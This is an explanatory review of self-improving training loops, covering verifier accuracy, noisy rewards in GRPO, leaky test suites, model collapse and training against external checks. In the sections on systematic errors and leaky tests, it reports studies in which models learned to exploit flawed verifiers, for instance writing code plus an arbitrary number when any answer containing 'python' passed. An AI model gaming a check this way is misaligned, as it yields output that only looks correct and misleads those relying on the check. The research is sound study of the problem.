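
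### Automating AI research

Some AI research tasks suit this kind of search. In one test, Anthropic gives its Claude models a working program that trains a small language model and asks them to make it faster. Claude can time each change and keep the ones that help, and it gets partial credit for every second saved. Anthropic both runs the test and reports the results.

*A-Evolve-Training* (2026) goes further and automates the fine-tuning of a 30-billion-weight model. It uses one public leaderboard as its outside check. That is better than a purely internal score, but the work covers only one model and one family of tasks, and the paper acknowledges that a broader benchmark would strengthen the claim.

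Open-ended questions have no such score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A second model gave similar results on one of the two papers.

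The agents could test whether their code ran, but they had no program to check whether an experiment addressed the question or a result was worth pursuing. The lack of such an evaluator is a plausible reason for the failure, but the experiment does not isolate it, because open-ended research also requires deciding how to divide up the problem and interpreting ambiguous evidence. Two papers are also a small sample. Researchers who have already answered a question may judge a different approach too harshly, but they also know the question well enough to notice weaknesses that an ordinary reviewer might miss.

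## How accurate a reward or filter must be

Evaluators make mistakes. A maths checker may reject 0.5 because the answer key has 1/2, and a buggy program may pass a short list of tests. Researchers use the term "verifier" for an evaluator that returns only pass or fail. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs it accepts. Youden's index, J, is TPR minus FPR.

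In the simplest theory, a loop that trains on its own outputs improves whenever J is above zero. In practice, training often needs a better verifier than that, mainly because real verifiers repeat the same mistakes.

### Filtering

Suppose a share a of a model's answers is correct, and a filter keeps only the answers that a verifier accepts. The correct share among the accepted answers is

a·TPR / (a·TPR + (1 − a)·FPR)

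With a = 0.3, TPR = 0.9 and FPR = 0.2, the verifier sees 300 correct and 700 wrong answers in every 1,000. It accepts 270 of the correct ones and 140 of the wrong ones, so 66% of the accepted answers are correct. If the model is retrained after each round and reproduces the accepted answers in the same proportions, the correct share of accepted answers rises to about 90% in the second round and about 98% in the third.

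Each round of filtering multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong answers by the filter's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate (TPR/FPR), which is 4.5 in this example. If the two rates are equal, the filter discards answers without changing the share that are correct. If wrong answers pass more often than correct ones, filtering makes the model worse. Swapping the two rates in the example would lower the correct share from 30% to 9% in one round.

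The gain per round also follows from the Price equation, if each accepted answer counts as one copy:

gain = J·a(1 − a) / (share of answers accepted)

In the example, this is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.41, or 36 percentage points. J determines whether the correct share rises or falls, but it doesn't determine how fast by itself. A filter that accepts 30% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones has J = 0.3, and it leaves only correct answers after one round. A filter that accepts every correct answer and 70% of the wrong ones also has J = 0.3, but it needs nine rounds to get from 30% to 90%. When a model can produce plenty of answers, rejecting many correct ones is therefore better than accepting many wrong ones.

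### Reinforcement learning with random errors

Reinforcement learning shifts the mix of answers more gradually. GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, repeats four steps for each question:

1. Sample a group of answers, for example eight.
2. Give each answer a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
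4. Adjust the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

If two of the eight answers pass, those two each get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six each get −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

On average, the verifier gives correct answers a reward of TPR and wrong answers a reward of FPR. The two averages differ by J, so the average advantages differ by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. From this, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive an equation for the share p of wrong answers to a question:

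dp/dt = −η·(J/σ)·p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. The equation is a form of the replicator equation, a standard model of natural selection in which a type becomes more common if its fitness is above average. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the outcome depends on the sign of J. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If J is zero, their share has no systematic trend, although it still fluctuates because each group is a small random sample. If J is negative, wrong answers take over. The factor p²(1 − p)² is largest when the model gets about half its attempts right, so it learns fastest from questions of medium difficulty.

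Rad and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, which solved about 12.8% of their Python problems before training. They checked each program with a thorough set of tests, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. They trained the model five times in each setting, for 1,410 steps per run.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
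| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. In the two rows with J = 0.3, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections, which also fits the theory. At the model's initial accuracy, J/σ is about 2.3 times as large with only false rejections as with only false acceptances, because fewer answers pass and the rewards vary less.

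The collapse at J = −0.1 was much faster than one would expect from such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues point out that a failing model may write longer answers. The training software cuts these off and scores them as zero, which could lower J further.

### Does noise change the end point?

Rad and colleagues argue that as long as J is positive, training on noisy rewards should eventually reach the same accuracy as training on perfect ones, but more slowly. At J = 0.5, it should take roughly twice as many steps.

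This conclusion assumes that the errors are random, J stays positive throughout training, and each update is small. It also assumes that the model solves each question at least occasionally, because reweighting cannot increase a share of zero. Finally, it assumes there is no KL penalty, a common addition to GRPO that discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. With a KL penalty, accuracy settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance, and that point depends on J.

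The experiment had no KL penalty, but it was too short to test the claim about the end point. Among the settings with positive J, accuracies still differed by about 6 points when training stopped. Even if the theory is right, progress can be too slow to reach the same end point in practice. Late in training, the share of wrong answers after t steps is proportional to 1/t² if the verifier never rejects a correct answer, but to 1/t if it sometimes does. With such rejections, reducing the share to a hundredth takes 100 times as many steps, rather than 10 times as many.

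Other experiments with random errors give mixed results. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python tasks. With noise in up to 20% of groups, the average result was within 1 point of the result without noise, and at 30% within about 2 points. They caution that their confidence intervals include larger losses and that the figures do not establish a general threshold.

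*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions (J = 0.2), compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed (J = 0.4). In another study, which used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending partly on the model.

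How the errors are spread also matters. Gupta and Joshi report that reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, more than reversing every reward in a slightly larger share of groups. GRPO's normalisation probably explains part of this. If all eight answers in a group are correct, reversing every reward leaves every advantage at zero. Reversing only one gives that answer an advantage of −2.65, so the model learns to avoid a correct answer.

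Rewards unrelated to correctness have J = 0 and should teach the model nothing. Yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Other model families gained little or got worse. One explanation is that clipping, GRPO's limit on how far an update can change an answer's probability, amplifies tendencies the model already has. Another is that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. A third is that the gains come from the strength of the original model. Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open and note that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, so it is unclear how well other models tolerate noisy rewards.

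### Errors that repeat

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of verifier error. Random errors occur with a probability that depends only on whether the answer is correct. Systematic errors depend on something in the question or the answer, such as its format.

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct, and the filter accepts all of them along with 2.9% of the wrong ones. J, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, is then 0.97. If the false acceptances are random, 99.8% of the accepted answers are correct after two rounds.

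Now suppose the filter always accepts one kind of wrong answer, which makes up 2% of all answers, and rejects every other wrong answer. J is again 0.97, and after one round 94% of the accepted answers are correct. But all the remaining wrong answers are of the kind the filter accepts, so J is now zero and further filtering has no effect.

If the filter also rejects a tenth of the correct answers at random, that one kind of wrong answer passes more often than correct answers. J starts at 0.87 but drops to −0.1 after the first round, and after 26 rounds most answers are wrong. J compares the average correct answer with the average wrong one, but selection acts on each kind of answer separately.

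Egashira and colleagues found similar effects when they trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With an accurate verifier, accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 90%. Learning was slower when the verifier made random errors or rejected correct answers written in a common format, but this had little effect on final accuracy. Even when the verifier rejected every correct answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

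Systematic false acceptances did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted wrong answers close to the right one, almost all wrong answers passed by about step 50, and learning stalled. Halving the accepted range by allowing errors in only one direction reduced the verifier's mistakes at the start but lowered final accuracy. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, because one model learned to write code followed by an arbitrary number. A verifier's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide if the model can learn to produce the errors.

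Egashira and colleagues planted these errors by hand in a single type of task. One study that Gupta and Joshi review found that training made the model worse when the judge was at most 81% accurate and better when it was at least 92% accurate. A judge that is right 81% of the time on both correct and wrong answers has J = 0.62, so a clearly positive J was not enough to improve the model in that study.

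### Correcting for known errors

If the error rates are known, it is possible to correct the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace a reward r with

(r − FPR)/J

With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a true positive rate of 0.8, a pass counts as 1.29 and a fail as −0.14, so the corrected reward averages 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Applying this correction before GRPO's normalisation has no effect, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the normalisation and use the corrected values directly as advantages.

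A second version needs only the rate of false rejections. It weights accepted answers by that rate and rejected answers by that rate minus one. The weights average zero for correct answers and −J for wrong ones, so on average the update only makes wrong answers less likely. The researchers estimate the rate during training by having a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers.

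One study compared several rewards on six sets of maths problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% before training and 31.6% after training with a rule-based answer checker. With one of the study's corrections for checker errors, it reached 33.7%. Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, and in this case those errors had little effect on the result.

A language model acting as the judge did worse. It raised the Qwen model only to 27.0% and lowered Llama-3.2-3B from 12.6% to 8.7%. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates from the same work for MATH-500, where a language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, which gives J = 0.50. If the judge was about as accurate during training, the Llama model got worse despite a positive J, but the error rates could have changed as the model's answers changed.

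In another test, the verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on their format, so J was 0.75 or 0.35. Uncorrected training still lowered the Qwen model's average from 20.3% before training to 17.6%, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. The theory for random errors does not predict that decline, and a KL penalty would not explain it either, since it only pulls the model back towards its starting point. The result is hard to reconcile with the gains that Rad and colleagues found at J = 0.3, but the two studies used different models and tasks.

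Corrections that assume random errors can also fail. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the second correction did not help, even with the true error rates, because some of the answer keys contained the model's own wrong answers. The damage from such keys varies widely. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct keys with the model's most common wrong answer. Most combinations of model and subject did nearly as well as normal with up to 30% wrong keys. Qwen models still improved in maths and science with 70% wrong keys, but Llama's results in both subjects got worse at 50%.

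### Leaky test suites

Verifiers in everyday use have unintended systematic errors. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each. A wrong program that passes these tests will pass every time. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 of the tasks, using either the original tests or a newer suite with about 105 tests per task, and kept everything else the same. Zhang chose the main analysis in advance.

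After 400 steps, the models trained on the stricter tests did only 0.20 points better on new problems, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. This was well within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set beforehand. But training improved the models by only about 2 points in total, so the less strict tests could still have lost roughly a third of that gain, given the interval.

The share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests did not grow during training. It also did not grow in longer runs with two other small models, although one of those runs had too little data to detect a modest rise. The theory of Rad and colleagues predicts that wrong answers die out when J is positive, but their share declined in only one of the three model families and stayed flat in the other two. The filter example predicts a flat share for wrong answers that always pass.

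Rewarded programs failed the stricter suite far more often on tasks with weak tests (45.9%) than on other tasks (2.1%). In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the task's own tests, every program that passed them failed the stricter suite, so all the positive reward in those groups went to faulty programs.

The stricter suite also has faults, so some of those programs were correct. Zhang audited all 2,821 false acceptances in the main experiment and classified 48% as real bugs, with an interval from 36% to 61%. The untrained models already produced many of the same wrong outputs, which suggests that training rewarded existing mistakes more than it created new ones.

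Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and measured how many passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. This predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs (a rank correlation of 0.80). Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the false acceptances. It is unknown whether larger models, or models trained for longer, would exploit the weak tests more.

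### Why mutating systems need a better score

A loop that mutates a system needs more than a positive J. Filtering only changes how often existing answers occur, so its Price equation has a selection term but no mutation term, and even a tiny advantage for correct answers adds up over many rounds. A mutating loop must also make up for the damage from each round of changes, so its score needs a minimum correlation with the true effects of those changes.

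Suppose each round of retraining also lowered the correct share by 3 points. With the original filter (TPR 0.9, FPR 0.2), the model would still improve, but it would level off at about 96% instead of approaching 100%. A filter with TPR 0.55 and FPR 0.5 (J = 0.05) gains at most 2.4 points per round. That would slowly bring the model close to 100% if retraining did no damage, but it is less than the 3-point loss, so the model would get worse from any starting point.

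Real training lies between these cases, because one set of weights produces all of a model's answers. An update that changes the mix of answers to maths questions can also affect other abilities, and a verifier that checks only maths answers cannot detect this. Gupta and Joshi report that, in experiments by Cai and colleagues, uncorrected noise lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a set of science questions, from 73.9% to 43.9%.

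## Retraining on unfiltered outputs

A loop that has no verifier and trains on everything the model writes should leave accuracy unchanged on average, as a loop with J = 0 does. But the model still changes, because each generation learns from a finite sample of the previous generation's output, and a finite sample never matches its source exactly. These mismatches add up over the generations and can cause model collapse.

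### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

The simplest model that collapses is a bell curve. In each round, n numbers are drawn from the current curve and a new bell curve is fitted to them.

The standard method of fitting, maximum likelihood, picks the curve that makes the sample most probable. It sets the variance to the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. A sample always lies closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance is too small on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/n. After t generations, the expected variance as a share of the original is

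(1 − 1/n)^t

With n = 100, the curve loses 1% of its variance per generation on average, and about 37% remains after 100 generations. The mean also drifts at random. After t generations, the variance of its position is a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/n)^t of the original variance, which equals the share the curve has lost on average. After 100 generations this is 63%, so the mean is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from where it started.

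The average of 37% is also higher than what remains in a typical run. The variance changes by a random factor in every generation, and a few runs with unusually high variance pull up the average. In half of all runs, less than about 13% of the variance remains.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes each variance estimate correct on average but does not prevent collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. The expected variance stays constant only because a shrinking fraction of runs have increasingly large variances.

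Bigger samples slow the process. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) shows that collapse is certain unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the loop retains its old data. Each generation adds an error with a variance of about 1/n, where n is the sample size, so the total variance stays finite only if the sample size grows faster than the number of generations. A biased estimate can require much faster growth. In one example from *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), the sample size has to grow faster than the square of the number of generations.

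### Why rare cases vanish first

On the original curve, about 1 value in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the variance shrinks to 37% and the mean stays the same, about 1 in 1.4 million lies more than three of the original standard deviations away. Values more than one original standard deviation away become only about three times as rare.

Rare words disappear in a similar way. Suppose each generation writes 1,000 words, and the next model copies the word frequencies in that text exactly. A word with share q is missing from the text with probability (1 − q)^1000. If it is missing, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so it can never return.

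| Share of the original text | Chance of loss in the first generation | Chance of loss within ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | practically zero | practically zero |
| 1% | 0.004% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 37% | 84% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 98% |

A larger sample protects rarer words, but the rarest can still disappear. With a million words per generation, a word that makes up one millionth of the text has a 37% chance of being lost in a single generation.

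If the process runs long enough, only one word survives. Shumailov and colleagues note that each word's chance of being the survivor equals its original share. Likewise, a model that answers a question correctly 70% of the time would end up always right in 70% of runs and always wrong in the other 30%. Average accuracy over many runs would stay at 70%, but each model would give the same answer every time.

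### Sampling error and random mutation

In an unfiltered loop, sampling errors resemble random mutations because nothing removes them. The selection term of the Price equation is zero on average, and each generation is trained on its predecessor's errors as if they were correct. Population geneticists call the process in the word example genetic drift.

The two kinds of error have opposite effects on variety. Mutation keeps introducing new characters, which turns the weasel phrase into noise. Pure resampling introduces nothing new, so its outputs eventually become identical.

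Language models can suffer from both. Shumailov and colleagues list two sources of error besides finite samples: a network may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may not find the best fit the network allows. These errors act more like mutations, because either can make a model produce text that its predecessor would never have written.

### The founding experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million weights, and published the results in *Nature* in July 2024. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. They then repeated three steps:

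1. Cut the original articles into blocks of 64 tokens and have the current model continue each block for another 64.
2. Collect the continuations into a synthetic dataset as large as the original.
3. Fine-tune the next model on this dataset.

After nine generations with no original text in the training data, perplexity on real articles had risen by 20 to 28 points. In another version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. That version used ten passes through the data instead of five, so the retained text may not explain the whole difference.

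The later models produced more of the text to which the original model assigned high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced. Given a passage about church architecture, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Discouraging repetition made the models worse, doubling their perplexity.

The damage was partial, since even a rise of 28 points leaves perplexity at about 62, far better than the 115 before fine-tuning. The models generated their text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random. This probably removed rare text faster than sampling error alone would have. But each generation of models wrote continuations of blocks of real text, which probably slowed the decline.

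### Replacing data or accumulating it

In the version without original text, each synthetic dataset replaced the one before. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with a loop that keeps the real data and adds each new synthetic batch to it.

Their theory uses linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of d inputs. Each generation produces T new examples, labelled by the latest model plus random noise of variance σ². The first model, trained on real data, has an expected error of

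E₁ = σ²d/(T − d − 1)

If each batch replaces the last, every generation adds another E₁, and the error after n generations is nE₁. If the batches accumulate, the error is

E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

This never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times E₁, however many generations follow. Batch i makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise shifts the model 1/i as much as it would alone. Squaring the shift gives 1/i², and the sum of these terms stays below π²/6.

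Accumulation also gives later models more data. To separate this effect from that of keeping old data, the researchers considered a loop that discards its old data but generates a synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one would be at each step. In this loop, the error grows with the logarithm of n.

| Generations | Error, data replaced | Error, data replaced by ever larger sets (approximate) | Error, data accumulated |
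|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

Experiments with language models of 9 million to 125 million weights gave the same ranking. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained every generation from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Prediction error rose when they replaced the data with synthetic data at each generation, rose more slowly when the synthetic sets grew each time, and stayed level or fell when they added synthetic data to the existing data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the "real" data also came from language models.

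Accumulation worked less well in a model that generates faces, where the error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared from the pictures.

Accumulation makes an unfiltered loop safer by bounding its error, but it gives the loop no way to improve. In the regression theory, the last model's error can be 64% higher than the first's, despite training on n times as much data, so the best choice would be to stop after the first generation.

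The assumption that data accumulate is fairly realistic. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. They call their setting pessimistic because it adds no new human text and filters nothing.

Linear regression is a much bigger simplification. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) extends the analysis to maximum-likelihood estimation in general. Under standard statistical assumptions, a loop that accumulates data can avoid collapse even as the share of real data falls towards zero. The paper also constructs cases outside those assumptions in which collapse comes arbitrarily fast, even though the original data stay in the training set. It is unclear whether large neural networks meet the assumptions.

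### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, apply a stricter test: whether a model keeps improving as its training set grows. They again use linear regression, with n now standing for the number of training examples and p₂ for the synthetic share. When n is large compared with the number of inputs d, the error is about

σ²d/n + p₂²c²

The ordinary error, σ²d/n, shrinks as the dataset grows, but the other term doesn't. It depends on c², which measures how far the rule behind the synthetic labels differs from the true one. Adding more data with the same mixture therefore eventually stops helping, and Dohmatob and colleagues warn that this can happen even when only 1% of the data is synthetic.

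However, the floor is very low when the synthetic share is 1%. If c² equals σ², the extra error matches the ordinary error only at 10,000 examples per input. The two match at 100 examples per input when the share is 10%, and at four when it is 50%.

This result is consistent with the π²/6 bound. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether error grows without limit over the generations. Dohmatob and colleagues apply a stricter test, which is whether error falls to zero as the dataset grows. In a loop that accumulates data, error can stay bounded without falling to zero.

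The floor also depends on the assumption that c² stays fixed. This assumption fits web text written by one outdated model, because collecting more of the text doesn't change how flawed it is. It fits less well when the model that writes the data keeps improving.

Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on children's stories and found that moderate amounts of good synthetic text slowed learning. They expect a plateau eventually, but the experiment did not show one. When they trained only on synthetic stories, deeper networks did better than shallower ones up to about 10 billion training tokens and worse beyond about 30 billion.

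### One term for several failures

Part of the dispute is about what "model collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found at least four meanings in the literature: error that grows without limit, outputs that shrink to one or a few types, outputs that become uniformly random, and artefacts that grow stronger with each generation. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still has no general definition. These failures need not occur together, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

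Claims about collapse also often leave out how long it takes. *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers use the term, considers a model that copies frequencies exactly, as in the word example. The expected number of generations until only one outcome remains is proportional to the number of samples per generation, so with a million samples, total collapse would take on the order of a million generations. The paper concludes that total collapse poses virtually no present threat if this model is taken at face value. Rare cases can still disappear within a few generations, so losing rare knowledge is the more pressing concern.

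### How much fresh real data is enough

Old real data can keep a loop stable, but they contain only limited information about the world. Two recent results concern loops that keep receiving new real data.

*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) studies training in which a fixed share α of the data is real. Suppose that without contamination the error would fall in proportion to t^(−p) over t generations. With contamination, the model still converges to the true distribution, at a rate of at least about

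t^(−min(p, α))

For many statistical estimates, p is one half, so halving the error takes four times as many generations. Keeping more than half the data real preserves this rate. With only 10% real data, halving the error at the guaranteed rate takes about 1,000 times as many generations.

Dohmatob and colleagues found that a fixed share of synthetic data leaves a permanent floor on the error, whereas here the error falls to zero. The difference is probably that the synthetic data here come from the loop's own model, which improves as real data arrive, rather than from a source with a fixed flaw. The assumption of fresh data is reasonable, since developers keep collecting human text. But they often cannot tell how much of the text on the web is human, and much of the rest comes from other companies' models.

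*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025; published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026) studies exponential families, a class of simple distributions that includes the bell curve. These models collapse when maximum-likelihood training uses only self-generated data, and their expected variety falls faster the more parameters they have. Adding a single real data point in every generation can prevent this collapse, however many self-generated points are used.

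One real point among a million can have this effect because sampling errors have no preferred direction. They move the model randomly, while the real point pulls it towards the truth on average. A weak pull is enough to stop a random walk from drifting away for good, as long as the pull is constant.

Adding one real point per generation is not enough to make the model accurate. The formula for the long-run distribution of the parameters implies that they vary about as much as an estimate from two real points would. For a bell curve of fixed width, the typical long-run error in the mean is about 0.7 standard deviations. With ten real points per generation, it is about 0.22. Saving one real point per generation and fitting the curve only to the saved points would be far more accurate, with a typical error of about 0.03 after 1,000 generations.

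King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism* presents the result as a basis for preventing collapse in larger models, but the theory does not show that one real document would protect a chatbot. Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that large networks operate in a very different regime, with far more parameters than classical statistics assumes.

They also find that regularisation, which pulls parameters towards values chosen in advance, can prevent collapse without any real data. Regularisation is common in practice, but the chosen values may be wrong. It also does not always work. In one of their examples, a model of random counts still collapses to zero.

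### Models that train on each other

A model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing. Developers routinely train small "student" models on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the students work well. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) explains this by drawing the models as a network, with an arrow from each model to every model that trains on its output.

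Natural data sources and models that no longer change are stable, because their errors stop growing. A model that retrains only on its own output is unstable, as is a closed group of models that train only on each other. A model collapses in the long run if it receives data from any unstable model, directly or through others. If every chain of training data leading to it traces back to a stable source, its error stays bounded.

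For example, a student that learns from a frozen teacher is safe from collapse, even if it never sees human text. But if the student also learns from a model that retrains only on its own outputs, it collapses too, because it learns that model's growing errors in every generation. Adding real data to the self-training model's training set would protect both.

Wu and colleagues assume that all models are trained to learn the same distribution, update in rounds and use only data from the latest round. They prove their results for linear regression and, with large samples, for a wider class of statistical estimates. In practice, developers keep old data and build models for different purposes. The assumed connections between models are realistic, though, since web text contains output from many models, and almost every current model has some path back to human text. The result concerns only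 whether error stays bounded, so a model with such a path could still be much worse than one trained directly on human text.

### Do closed loops have to degenerate?

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) apply the research on collapse to the idea of runaway self-improvement. A successor that learns to reproduce its predecessor's outputs perfectly is the same model, and if it learns imperfectly, nothing in the training makes the difference an improvement. They conclude that "closed-loop distribution matching is not itself an improvement operator."

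This is a narrower claim than that every loop without a minimum share of real data must degenerate. Zenil and colleagues reject that stronger version, because even a vanishing share can be enough. In a simple mixture model, let α₁, α₂ and so on be the real shares in successive generations. The fraction of the initial error that remains after t generations is

(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − α_t)

This product approaches zero when the real shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but never falls below one half when they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The total amount of correction matters, and it can grow without limit even if each generation receives less than the last. The formula assumes that real data matches the truth exactly, so it leaves out sampling error.

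The formula also shows that a model can recover when real data return. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes collapse as generally irreversible, but that holds only while the loop stays closed. A developer who has kept the original data or an earlier model can also start again.

Another part of the argument rests on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Under this theorem, processing data cannot add information about the outside world, so a closed loop cannot gain new facts about the world by rewriting its own output. It could still work out consequences of the information it already has, just as a mathematician can prove new theorems from old axioms. Zenil and colleagues accept this, and hold that the theorem limits how much information about the world a loop can have, not how well the loop can use it.

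They also tested 26 versions of language models with 0.8 billion to 35 billion weights on sequences of symbols produced by small programs. After 24 symbols, the best model's predictions were 4.5 bits worse than those of a simple counting method, and the median model's were 36.5 bits worse. These tests measure how well language models approximate an ideal form of prediction. They involve no retraining, so they are not evidence that closed loops degenerate.

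The argument applies only if a loop's examples, targets and judgments all come from the same family of models, with no independent sign of what is correct. Most current training is different, because developers add human text or use external checks such as tests and answer keys. Zenil and colleagues explicitly exclude such systems, even those that run without people. The argument also does not rule out all gains from unchecked outputs, since a model can learn to use its existing abilities more reliably.

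## Training on outputs that pass an external check

A loop can get past these limits if something other than the model decides which outputs to keep. The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Sample many attempts at each task.
2. Check each attempt against something outside the model, such as an answer key or a program.
3. Train the model on the attempts that pass.
4. Repeat with the new model.

### From board games to proofs

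DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. Its neural network started with random weights and played against itself, and the rules determined who won. Before each move, a search program explored possible continuations and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's moves and the winner, which made it a stronger player for the next games.

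Self-play also keeps the opponent at the right difficulty, because both sides use the same network and stay evenly matched as it improves. Even random play produces some wins, so the network has something to learn from at the start.

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022) applied this method to language models. Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning on questions with known answers, then fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to the right answer. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the right answer and asked for reasoning that would lead to it.

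An answer key exists only for problems that somebody has already solved, but some fields don't need one. An interpreter can run code and compare the result with what the task requires. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so a wrong proof cannot pass by luck, although somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, trained on proofs that Lean had accepted.

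### What the check adds

A pass-or-fail verdict provides at most one bit of information, which happens when the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 1%, the average verdict provides about 0.08 bits, and if the model always passes or always fails, the verdict provides no information.

These small amounts are useful because checking is often much easier than solving. A model may need hundreds of attempts to find the factors of a large number, but one multiplication shows whether an attempt is right. The check identifies the correct attempt, and training on it makes similar attempts more common.

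An answer key adds outside knowledge, since people worked out or measured the answers. An interpreter or proof checker works out the consequences of fixed rules without the mistakes a language model makes, but it adds no facts about the world.

### A model that writes its own tasks

STaR still needs people to supply the questions. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one language model both invent programming tasks and solve them. To set a task, the model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The model then has to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that makes the program produce a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples of inputs and outputs. Python also checks the answers.

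The model earns a reward for good tasks as well as for correct answers. If it solves a proposed task in a share s of its attempts, the reward for proposing the task is

1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

Impossible or trivial tasks get no reward, because their verdicts carry no information. Zhao and colleagues write that tasks of moderate difficulty get the highest reward, although the formula gives the highest reward to a task solved in only one attempt. Their claim holds on average, because the model usually fails a very hard task in every attempt, and the task then gets no reward. With eight attempts, for example, the expected reward is highest for tasks that the model solves about 26% of the time.

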